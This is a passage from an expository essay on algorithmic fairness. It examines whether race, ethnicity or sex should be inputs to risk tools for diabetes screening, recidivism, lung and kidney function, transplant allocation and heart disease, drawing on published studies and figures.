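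### Diabetes screening without race and ethnicity

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, measured these errors with data from the 2011 to 2018 National Health and Nutrition Examination Surveys, which combine interviews and laboratory tests for a sample of the American population. They included about 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 who were not pregnant and had a BMI between 18.5 and 50. Earlier research suggests that screening for type 2 diabetes is worthwhile for patients with a risk above 1.5%, even after counting costs such as lost working time. The United States could afford to screen every adult, so screening one patient does not prevent another from being screened.

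One model predicted diabetes risk from age and BMI, and another also used race and ethnicity. Among people the first model put at 1% risk, about 0.5% of White people and 1.6% of Asian people had diabetes. The first model also underestimated the risk for Black and Hispanic people. The second model had no such systematic errors.

A hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 scores about 1.15% on the first model, too low to get a screen. Yet close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes, so this patient should expect to benefit from screening. A hypothetical 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 scores 1.9% and gets a screen, although only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes. The second model reverses both decisions. Across the whole sample, leaving out race and ethnicity meant that nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a worthwhile screen, and about 9% of White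 patients got one that was not worthwhile.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used the same data to test whether adding ten more inputs would fix the first model. These included sex, waist circumference, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance and food security. The scores were still miscalibrated between groups.

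However, including race does not correct a model trained on the wrong outcome. The survey included a blood test for everyone, so Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could count people with undiagnosed diabetes. They also trained a model only on doctors' diagnoses. Although race was one of its inputs, its scores were too low for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A likely reason is that people with less access to doctors are less likely to be diagnosed.

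### Equal rates in the same population

Suppose a clinic uses the better model, with race and ethnicity included, but must screen the same share of each group. With a single threshold of 1.5%, it would screen 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients, or about 85% overall. To keep the same total, it could screen the riskiest 85% of each group. The threshold would fall to about 1% for White patients and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients.

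The clinic would then screen an extra 9% of White patients. Their risks are between 1% and 1.5%, so it would take between 67 and 100 screens to find one case. The clinic would also stop screening 8% of Asian patients, even though finding a case among them takes only 40 to 67 screens.

Equalising false negative rates has almost the same effect. With the single threshold, the clinic would miss 1.7% of diabetes cases among White patients and less than 0.1% among Asian patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%. For every 1,000 people with diabetes in each group, the clinic would then detect ten more White patients and miss at least six more Asian patients.

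In this population, ignoring race and equalising rates between races harm the same people, although the two are often seen as opposite approaches to fairness. Both deny worthwhile screens to Asian patients and give White patients screens whose burdens outweigh the benefits.

### How much the omission costs

A miscalibrated score can still lead to mostly good decisions. Coots and colleagues estimated how much patients would gain from including race in a diabetes model. As in the example above, they treated finding one case as worth the cost of 70 screens, and they put the full cost of a screen to the patient at $100. The average gain was about $1.50 per person. It was $7.77 for Asian people, $1.60 for White people, and about five cents for Hispanic and Black people.

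The gain is small partly because most people get the same decision either way: 84% of Asian people, 93% of White people, 96% of Hispanic people and 97% of Black people. (The shares whose decision changed, 16% of Asian people and 7% of White people, are close to the 14% and 9% in the other analysis.) It is also small because most people whose decision does change are near the threshold, where a screen is worth about as much as it costs. The hypothetical Asian patient, at about 2% risk, loses the equivalent of $40 by missing a screen, and the White patient, at 1.3%, loses the equivalent of $9 by having one.

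But $7.77 is an average that includes the 84% of Asian people who lose nothing. Dividing it by the 16% whose decision changes gives a loss of about $49 each. This is also an average, because about one in 50 of them has diabetes that a screen would have caught and, on these assumptions, loses $6,900, while each of the others saves the $100 cost of a screen. So the omission matters little to a patient deciding whether to have a test, but rather more to a health system responsible for millions of patients.

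In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for three other diseases. They started with models that include race and that American guidelines recommend, then removed race by averaging. For example, they calculated each person's lung cancer risk four times, as if the person were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and averaged the results, weighting each by how common that group was among people with the same other risk factors. The last two columns of the table give net benefit per 10,000 people, where one unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has or will have the disease.

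| | Decision | Threshold | Same decision with and without race | Net benefit without race | Gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | Preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT scan | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Adding race increases the net benefit by about 0.5% for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. No racial group gains more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases. The groups that gain most are those with the worst estimates when race is left out: Black people for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. Without race, the model overestimates Asian people's risk of breast cancer and Hispanic people's risk of lung cancer, so these two groups gain by avoiding unnecessary drugs and scans.

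These estimates assume that the original models are right about each group. If they are not, removing race might do less harm than the table suggests, or might even help. The researchers also could not train new models without race, and such models might have made up for some of the loss by using other information. Finally, the researchers assumed that finding a disease is equally valuable in every group. If early treatment helps one group much more than another, including race could be more valuable than estimated.

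The gains from including race are larger when places are scarce, because the threshold then depends on the number of places and people just below it may lose a great deal. If clinics could screen only the riskiest half of Americans for diabetes, the cut-off would be about 6%, and a person at that risk who missed out would lose the equivalent of 3.2 screens, or $320. In the diabetes study, Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would benefit racial minorities about ten times as much under this limit as without it. In their later study, they consider a shortage in which only the riskiest quarter of people, those with a heart disease risk above 12%, can have statins. Adding race would then raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 units per 10,000 people, from 533. Some of the extra statins they received would otherwise have gone to lower-risk patients in other groups,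 who could also have benefited.

An omission that hardly matters when a doctor and patient discuss a test can therefore matter a lot when a hospital rations treatment. Coots and colleagues don't recommend including race in every case, because they think the clinical gains may not outweigh strong reasons against it, such as a loss of trust in doctors.

### Sex in recidivism tools

In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a criminal risk tool that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared men and women with the same COMPAS score in Broward County. At a score of 7, more than 60% of men but fewer than 50% of women reoffended. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, and there was a similar two-point difference at other scores. A judge who applied the same cut-off to everyone would jail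 some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

The percentages are probably too high, because ProPublica's data file overstated rearrests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* finds that, in the corrected file, defendants who reoffend start to outnumber those who do not at a score of almost 7, instead of just above 5. But there is no obvious reason why that mistake would create a gap between men and women.

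Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp found the same pattern in 2016 in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a federal tool that probation officers use to decide who needs close supervision and help after a conviction. The PCRA does not use sex as an input. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises their study of 14,310 federal offenders. The researchers expected to find little bias, and the PCRA did predict arrests well for both men and women. Risk also rose with score to a similar degree for both. But at the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. Among people rated as moderate risk (scores of 10 to 12), 52% of men and 37% of women reoffended.

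The error is larger for women because there are far fewer of them. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) describes another study of about 96,400 people under federal supervision, 15% of whom were women. If women made up the same share of the moderate group, a single estimate for everyone in it would be about 50%, which is 2 percentage points too low for men and 13 too high for women.

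Officers can correct this by keeping the same score and interpreting it differently for men and women, as Skeem and colleagues recommend. They found that men had slightly higher scores on average, entirely because of longer criminal histories. Since sentencing guidelines already count criminal history, they doubted that the tool would add to any disadvantage for men. They warned that their results may not apply to other tools or to offenders in state systems. The outcome was arrest, so label bias could account for part of the difference.

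The PCRA studies also suggest that group characteristics should not all be treated alike. Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the tool on 34,794 Black and white offenders and found that a given score meant essentially the same probability of rearrest for both groups. However, the PCRA overestimated the risk of older offenders and underestimated that of younger ones even though it already uses age, so including a characteristic helps only if the model gives it the right weight.

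In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether risk scores could use sex as an input. The trial judge had seen a COMPAS risk report before sentencing Loomis, who argued that any use of sex in the scores violated his right to due process. The State replied that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both. The court agreed and held that using sex made the scores more accurate, which served defendants as well as the justice system. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him. The judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

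The Wisconsin court ruled only on due process, because Loomis made no equal protection claim. He did cite *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the United States Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had statistics to support the difference, but the Supreme Court refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about groups override the right to equal protection. The Wisconsin decision did not settle whether the Equal Protection Clause allows a court to use sex in this way.

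The court also did not know how COMPAS used sex, because the formula was a trade secret. Loomis said the tool counted sex as a risk factor. The State said it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. If that comparison produces a rank, the riskiest tenth of women get the same score as the riskiest tenth of men, who reoffend more. A judge who read the two scores as equal risks would overestimate the women's risk, even though the tool had taken sex into account.

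The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision. It also required that judges receive a written warning that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The same is true of any risk score. Removing sex would make the group larger and more varied, but the score would still be a prediction about a group.

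### Objections to using group membership

Many critics object to including race in medical tools because of how it may affect what doctors and patients believe about race. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Jones and Cerdeña, two critics of the work by Manski and colleagues, argue that using race in medicine legitimises the concept. Jones thinks it encourages people to believe that race is real and to use it more widely. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues likewise worry that tools that use race could strengthen beliefs in inherent differences between races, and note that many patients in marginalised groups already distrust the health system.

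The calculations of net benefit leave out this kind of harm, so they cannot rebut the objection, but they do show how large the harm would have to be to outweigh the benefit. For diabetes screening, it would have to exceed about $1.50 per person on average, or nearly $8 per Asian person, which seems quite possible. When hospitals are rationing treatment, it would have to be much larger. Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues that it would be a serious mistake to let patients' offence at the use of race stop efforts to make risk assessment more accurate. That may be right, but offence also has medical consequences if it keeps patients away from doctors.

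Critics also point out that racial categories are crude. "Asian" covers people with very different ancestry, diets and incomes, and many people belong to more than one category. Manski acknowledges this but thinks the categories are still useful overall. In the example at the start of this section, suppose group B, with its average risk of 2.2%, consists of two equal halves with risks of 1.2% and 3.2%. Using the group still leads to better decisions on average than ignoring it. But the doctor now screens everyone in group B, including the lower-risk half, for whom screening is not worthwhile and who would have been better off if the doctor had ignored the group. A model with crude categories still averages over people with different risks, only in smaller groups, so the argument for including race equally supports replacing it with something more precise.

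Others object that race stands in for causes that nobody has measured. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that tools that treat race as a sign of biological difference have led to inappropriate and harmful treatment. They want tools to consider social and environmental factors instead. Some critics say that a tool should include race only if it has a plausible causal link to the disease. Manski replies that prediction does not need a causal link. If a group has more diabetes, its members benefit from earlier screening whether the cause is genes, diet or poverty.

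That reply is correct, but *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), which returns to the debate, adds an important qualification by defending the use of statistical association for prediction "within a population". If race stands in for polluted air, the association may weaken when the air gets cleaner, or may not exist in another city. A model that used direct measurements of pollution could adjust. Manski and Mullahy agree that better measures should eventually replace race, and describe the need for race as temporary. The difficulty is what to do until those measures exist. In the diabetes study, ten extra inputs, including income, health insurance and food security, were not enough to replace race.

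Manski and colleagues use a two-stage model to address a related argument, that doctors should not treat the effects of racism as facts about a patient. In the first stage, society can spend money to reduce the disadvantages that make some groups sicker. In the second, a doctor treats patients whose risks are already set. Better policy in the first stage would do more to reduce inequality, but a doctor who ignored the remaining differences in the second would only give worse care to the people whose disadvantages society had failed to reduce.

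The same disagreement exists about sex in criminal justice. *Women's Risk Factors and Their Contributions to Existing Risk/Needs Assessment* (2010) notes that some researchers fault existing tools for lacking measures of relationships, depression, parenting problems and self-esteem. Tools could therefore measure more of what distinguishes one woman's risk from another's, instead of simply lowering every woman's score.

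The objection is stronger when the model predicts what doctors do instead of what patients need. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models with and without race as an input for emergency department patients. The researchers think race was probably a proxy for social factors affecting both the patients' condition and the doctors' decisions. They warn that including it could lead a model to underestimate the chance of admission for some groups, and suggest that race may be more useful for checking a model for unfairness than for making predictions. If doctors admit too few patients from one group, a model that uses group membership can learn to repeat the mistake. The proof by Manski and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to the patient.

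Whether including race diverts care from minorities to White patients, as some critics say, depends on the tool. Including race in the diabetes model leads to more screening of Asian patients and less of White patients. In the older equation for kidney function, it made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier, which could delay their treatment or their placement on the transplant list.

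## Lung, kidney and heart equations without race: who gains and who loses

A lung-function equation estimates what a healthy person's result would be, and doctors compare a patient's result with that estimate to judge whether the patient is ill. This makes the equation harder to check than a diabetes model, which researchers can check against blood tests. Changing the estimate changes how many people count as ill, even though their lungs are the same. American medical bodies have recently taken race out of the standard equations for lungs, kidneys and heart disease. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions making similar changes.

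### One breath, two expected values

A patient taking a lung test blows as hard as possible into a spirometer. The main result is the FEV1, the volume of air that comes out in the first second. A reference equation gives the FEV1 expected of a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height, and the doctor expresses the patient's result as a percentage of that value. The equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published in 2012 also took account of race, but its 2022 equation, GLI-Global, does not. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that GLI-Global is a weighted average of the race-specific equations.

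Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025), in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, put the lung function of Black people 12% to 15% below that of White people of the same age, sex and height. Suppose, in round numbers, that the 2012 equations predict an FEV1 of 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.4 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, that the 2022 equation predicts 3.7 litres for both, and that each man's measured FEV1 is 2.75 litres.

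| | Expected in 2012 | Result in 2012 | Expected in 2022 | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 3.4 litres | 81% | 3.7 litres | 74% |
| White man | 4.0 litres | 69% | 3.7 litres | 74% |

If both men are veterans whose lungs were damaged in service, and their other results are normal, removing race from the equation changes their disability pay. The Department of Veterans Affairs gives a 10% disability rating for an FEV1 between 71% and 80% of the expected value, and a 30% rating between 56% and 70%. The Black man goes from no rating to 10%, worth $1,991 a year at 2023 rates. The White man drops from 30% to 10% and loses about $4,110 a year, but he can now become a firefighter, because the professional standard excludes people below 70%. A Black man who breathed out 2.5 litres would fall from 74% to 68% and be excluded.

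Which equation is right depends on why the averages differ. If healthy Black people have smaller lungs for their height, the 2022 equation leads to a diagnosis of disease in some people who have none. If the difference comes from poverty, bad air or poor medical care, the 2012 equations treated damage as normal. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces the adjustment back to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who measured lower lung function in enslaved people and took it as proof that they were fit for slavery. A 1974 study of asbestos workers found a 13% difference without accounting properly for social and environmental causes, and manufacturers built a version of that figure into spirometers around the world. This history is a good reason to distrust the adjustment, but we can't tell from it how much of the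 difference is harmless.

### Millions of changed results

Harvard Medical School's *New analysis estimates the effects of race-neutral lung function testing* describes a 2024 study in which James Diao, Raj Manrai and others estimated how many people would be affected. They used data on 369,077 people from American and British surveys, health studies and transplant records, and projected the results onto the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete a good-quality lung test.

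Switching equations could change whether 12.5 million people count as having a lung impairment. Most of the changes concern non-obstructive impairment, in which a person breathes out too little air but a normal share of it in the first second. This can point to stiff lungs, weak muscles or the early stages of other disease. Findings of non-obstructive impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people and 77% among Hispanic people. The table gives the projected net changes for Black and White Americans, with COPD standing for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which narrows the airways.

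| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-obstructive impairment | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Ineligible for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate to severe rating for work-related impairment | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Disability payments to veterans, per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

Payments would rise by an average of about $5,100 a year for 216,000 Black veterans and fall by about $3,500 for 150,000 White veterans. The firefighting figures overstate the practical effect because they include many people who would never apply.

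The new equation can both help and harm Black patients. A lower percentage of predicted lung function can bring a Black patient an earlier diagnosis and a disability payment, but it can also make them lose a job or pay more for life insurance. It may also prevent them from having an operation. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases of lung cancer. With race-neutral results, the share of Black patients referred for surgery fell from 79% to 53%. Some of those patients would miss a possible cure, while others would avoid an operation their lungs could not have withstood.

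Results from clinics match the direction of the projections. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that, among safety-net patients, the new equation moved 14.7% of Black patients' FEV1 results from normal to abnormal and 10% of White patients' results from abnormal to normal. No results in either group moved the other way.

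### Why similar accuracy does not settle the choice

Manrai's team also tested how well each equation predicted symptoms, hospital admissions, new disease and death. They used the C statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the AUROC. The two equations' C statistics differed by between −0.008 and 0.011, which is very little. We can't conclude from this that the choice of equation hardly matters, or that removing race does no harm.

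As with ADNEX, the C statistic depends only on the order in which a test ranks people. For Black men of the age and height in the example above, the new equation divides each result by 3.7 instead of 3.4, which lowers every percentage by about 8% of its value. The men stay in the same order, so the C statistic within this group cannot change, even though many more of them may fall below 80%.

Removing race from the equation mainly changes how people of different races rank against each other, and some of the data contained few such pairs. UK Biobank, a large British health study, supplied 290,136 of the 369,077 people, and 95% of its participants were White. In about nine out of ten random pairs of participants, both people would be White. The new asthma cases came from this study, so including or removing race could not have changed the C statistic for new asthma much.

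The difference appears once there is a cut-off. When Manrai's team flagged everyone whose result was below the 5th percentile for healthy people, the race-neutral equation had higher sensitivity and lower specificity among Black people for most outcomes, and lower sensitivity and higher specificity among White and Hispanic people. Changing the equation therefore works much like changing the decision threshold separately for each group, and the best threshold depends on what happens to the people flagged. More false positives may be acceptable when the aim is to find lung disease early, but not when each one means somebody loses a job. Hospitals, employers and pension offices all use the same equation, and there is no reason to expect one set of thresholds to suit them all. Manrai's team suggest reconsidering whether to compare patients with a normal value at all.

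Following the people whose category changes is a more useful test. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* did this. Black patients who moved from normal to abnormal had a later course similar to that of Black patients who were abnormal under both equations. White patients who moved from abnormal to normal resembled White patients who were normal under both. This is the best evidence here that the new categories are medically right, but it comes from a single medical centre and does little to show whether the extra diagnoses led to better treatment.

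Zavorsky and colleagues argue for keeping race in lung function equations. They fitted their own equations to data from 3,771 people with normal results, and including race improved the fit by a standard statistical criterion. For Black and White patients, it reduced the typical error in predicted FEV1 and lung capacity from 0.36 to 0.33 litres, although this gain was statistically significant on only one of their two tests. The better fit shows that race helps predict lung volume among people with normal results, but not whether a lower volume is harmless.

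They also report that 45% of the Black patients whom the race-neutral equation diagnosed with airway obstruction were false positives. But their benchmark was the race-specific equation rather than evidence of disease, which assumes that the race-specific equation is always right. The 45% therefore measures only how often the two equations disagree.

Professional opinion has moved faster than the outcome research. The American Thoracic Society recommended GLI-Global in 2023. In the survey *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, 64% of respondents preferred race-neutral equations and only 9% (six people) wanted to keep race-specific ones.

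### Kidney function has a right answer

Kidney equations are easier to judge because they estimate something doctors can measure. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. Doctors can measure it by injecting a substance and tracking how fast it leaves the blood. This is slow, so they usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail.

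Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, describe how race came to be used in estimating kidney function (eGFR). The first widely used equation, from 1999, raised the result by 21% for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle on average. A later creatinine equation raised it by 16%.

The adjustment mattered most near 20, the estimate at which an American patient can join the transplant list and start to accumulate waiting time without being on dialysis. With an unadjusted estimate of 18, a White patient would qualify, but the 16% increase would raise a Black patient's estimate to 21. The Black patient would have to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.2. If their kidneys were losing 2 points a year, getting from 20 to 17.2 would take nearly a year and a half. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021),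 in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and confirmed that these patients reached the threshold sooner when the equation left out race. They also found that the common estimates matched measured kidney function poorly.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Its developers, led by Lesley Inker, had refitted the whole formula instead of just deleting the race adjustment. They compared both equations with measured GFR. The old equation's estimates were too high by a median of 3.7 points for Black people and 0.5 for everyone else. The new equation's estimates were too low by a median of 3.6 points for Black people and too high by 3.9 for everyone else.

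With the new equation, the error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, while the error for other patients grew. An estimate that is too high can delay diagnosis and a place on the transplant list, while one that is too low can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug. People who think a delayed transplant is the worse mistake have good reason to prefer the new equation for Black patients, but some other patients will now be diagnosed later.

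Much of this trade-off comes from relying on creatinine. Levels of cystatin C, a protein that nearly all cells produce, depend less on muscle and race. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding cystatin C to the race-free equation reduces the differences between racial groups. International guidelines from 2024 advise against using race, and recommend measuring both markers when creatinine alone is unreliable and the result will affect treatment.

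The old adjustment also divided patients into only two groups, Black people and everyone else. GMJ News' *New kidney function equations show promise across ethnic groups* (2026) reports on a British study in which two newer equations were more accurate across ethnic groups and improved most clearly for South Asian patients. Nobody has yet shown that using these equations improves patients' health.

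### What happened on the transplant list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from July 27, 2022. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The share of new Black candidates who joined the waiting list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. The share of Black kidney recipients who got their transplant before needing dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%.

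| | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants before | 13,993 | 20,998 | 9,695 | 3,621 |
| Transplants after | 16,488 | 21,843 | 10,903 | 4,144 |
| Chance of a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing, before | 23.7% | 20.6% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| The same chance, after | 26.9% | 21.8% | 23.9% | 21.3% |
| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, before | 5.14 | 6.35 | 5.81 | 5.01 |
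| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, after | 4.27 | 5.17 | 4.14 | 4.47 |

Black patients' share of all transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. If their share had stayed the same, they would have received about 980 fewer kidneys over the two years. But the new equation doesn't explain every change in the table. Asian candidates' chance of a transplant within a year rose by as much as Black candidates' did, although the old adjustment had never applied to them. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group, with the largest fall among Hispanic candidates.

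A second policy began in January 2023, so its effects overlap with those of the first. It required hospitals to find the Black candidates on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment, and to credit them with the lost waiting time. HealthDay (2026) summarises a study of 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black, by Rohan Khazanchi's team. By June 2025, hospitals had credited 21,119 people with a median of 1.7 years. The average wait is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), so this is a large gain. By the end of the study, 7,484 of those credited had received a kidney.

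Khazanchi's team looked for a sudden change when the policy started, which is a better test than comparing two long periods. The transplant rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then gradually fell. The rate for all other candidates did not jump significantly, and then fell at the same pace. According to ConsultantLive, transplants from deceased donors, which are allocated through the waiting list, increased among Black candidates both before and after dialysis. Transplants from living donors did not change significantly.

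In a commentary on the study, the physician L. Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. That may be too strong, because the credits reorder the waiting list without adding kidneys. If the supply had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 Black listings would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 among everyone else, since other patients account for more than twice as many listings. The study estimated a gain of 0.6 per 1,000 for these patients, which was not distinguishable from zero. But the total number of transplants was growing, so they could have received as many kidneys as before and still fewer than they would have without the credits.

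I don't consider that an injustice, because the credits restore places that patients lost under the old equation. It is still a transfer, but the credits can be defended without denying that.

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. CU Anschutz reports a similar national figure, with 32% of Black candidates' listings credited in the first year. Khazanchi suggests this may be because some patients learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test results, and because some hospitals have more staff to search old records. Obayemi and colleagues saw the second problem at a large transplant centre in Chicago. Of 274 Black patients under review, 109 received credit, 104 did not because the centre could not find the necessary test results, and another nine had died. Credit therefore depends on having had regular blood tests years ago,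 and many of the patients who had the least care miss out. OPTN (2025) has proposed stricter rules on notifying candidates, including a deadline of 10 business days for telling them the outcome.

### Cancer drugs and clinical trials

A lower estimate of kidney function can mean less treatment for patients with cancer. The kidneys clear many cancer drugs, so doctors reduce the dose or withhold the drug when kidney function is poor, and clinical trials often exclude these patients. A common cut-off for cisplatin, a standard chemotherapy drug, is a GFR of 60. Removing the 16% race adjustment lowers a Black patient's estimate from 65 to 56, which is too low for cisplatin under that cut-off.

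Costa e Silva and colleagues review two studies of this effect. The first simulated doses of ten drugs for 340 Black patients who had joined early-stage cancer trials between 1995 and 2010. Removing race from the older equation increased the number who would be ineligible or need a lower dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The second study found that Black patients had 48% higher odds of being ineligible for cisplatin under the 2021 equation than under the older one, while other patients had 27% lower odds.

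The first study concluded that removing race could lead to undertreatment of Black patients. But neither study measured GFR, so nobody knows which of these patients could safely have taken a full dose. If the old equation overestimated a patient's GFR, the lower dose protects them from poisoning, but if the new equation underestimates it, they lose part of a treatment that might have worked.

Many people with cancer lose muscle and so produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. In a Brazilian study of adults with solid tumours, the 2021 creatinine equation overestimated measured GFR by a median of 10 points, and 22% of its estimates were wrong by more than 30%. Adding cystatin C cut that share to 10%. With a European race-free equation, the share was 10% using creatinine alone and 5% using both markers. The versions with race were only slightly more accurate,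 so choosing a better race-free method reduced large errors far more than restoring race would have. Costa e Silva and colleagues suggest measuring GFR directly, or adding cystatin C, for Black patients whose estimates fall close to a cut-off.

*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that American health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

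### PREVENT and the risk of heart disease

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, introduced in 2023, estimate a person's risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure over the next 10 or 30 years. Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* that the developers left out race because including it might suggest that racial differences in risk are genetic. Doctors can instead add a measure of deprivation based on the patient's zip code. Harris and colleagues object that an area's average can misrepresent individuals who live there.

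Harris and colleagues include race in their own model, which they built from the records of 6,940 adults in one Pennsylvania-based health system who had used cocaine or methamphetamine. Within three years, 35.9% of the Black patients and 20.7% of the White patients had heart disease, a stroke or heart failure. Harris and colleagues calculate that removing race would make the model underestimate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points, and warn that this error would affect the group with the most disease.

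Most of the 15-point gap between Black and White patients disappears once the model accounts for age, smoking, blood pressure, medication and type of drug. The remaining difference is uncertain. Black patients had 11% higher odds of an event, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 27% higher. The 3-point figure also assumes that race is deleted from the finished formula and nothing else changes. Training a model without race would change its other terms. Since 59% of the patients were Black, averaging would leave a typical Black patient's estimate roughly 1 point too low and other patients' estimates between 1 and 2 points too high.

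Harris and colleagues did not test PREVENT itself, and their patients have far more heart disease than the general population it was designed for. An estimate by Coots and colleagues is more relevant to that population. They found that adding race to a heart disease model changed the decision about statins for only 2% of people. Better data may matter more than including race. Horsfall and colleagues describe a 2018 revision that refitted the older American heart equations, which had overestimated most patients' risk, on a more diverse population. This made the equations more accurate, especially for Black Americans, and narrowed the gap between Black and White patients in statin recommendations.

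## Telling a clinically relevant difference from a fault in the data or model

The dispute over lung equations was about whether a difference between groups was harmless or a sign of damage. Whenever a risk score works better for one group than for another, we similarly have to ask whether the gap comes from a real difference in disease or from a fault in the data or model. The remedy depends on the answer, because better records can correct a faulty measurement but cannot remove a real difference in disease.

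### Where a gap can come from

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, start from a standard way of dividing up a model's error. Imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a new sample of patients. Take patients who share the same inputs, and count the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Then:

expected squared error = (average prediction − true risk)² + variance of the predictions + true risk × (1 − true risk)

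The first term is large when the model fits these patients poorly, however many records it learns from. The second is large when the predictions change a lot from one training sample to the next, which tends to happen in groups with few records. The third, irreducible error, remains even if the model is perfect, because people with identical inputs can have different outcomes.

Suppose patients have a true risk of 30% and the models predict 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The expected squared error is 0.2225, of which 0.0025 comes from bias, 0.01 from variance and 0.21 from irreducible error. For patients at 10% risk, the irreducible error is only 0.09. A group with more disease can therefore have more than twice the error of another group even when nothing is wrong with the data or the model.

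The task can also be harder in one group for reasons unrelated to how common the disease is. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study of chest X-rays in which a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some conditions, including collapsed lung. A likely reason is that breast tissue obscures part of the image. More X-rays of women would not solve that problem, but another type of scan might help. The gap is therefore "irreducible" only with the present inputs. Petersen and colleagues think every cause of a gap can in principle be fixed, although fixing this one requires new measurements or a different prediction task.

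More records and better models can reduce only the first two terms. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the largest group has the most influence. If the same inputs imply a different risk in a small group than in a large one, a simple model will mostly fit the large group. A more flexible model could fit both, but it needs enough records from the small group to learn the difference. Equal numbers of records do not guarantee equal results. When Petersen's team trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, replacing some of the men's scans with women's slightly improved the results for both sexes.

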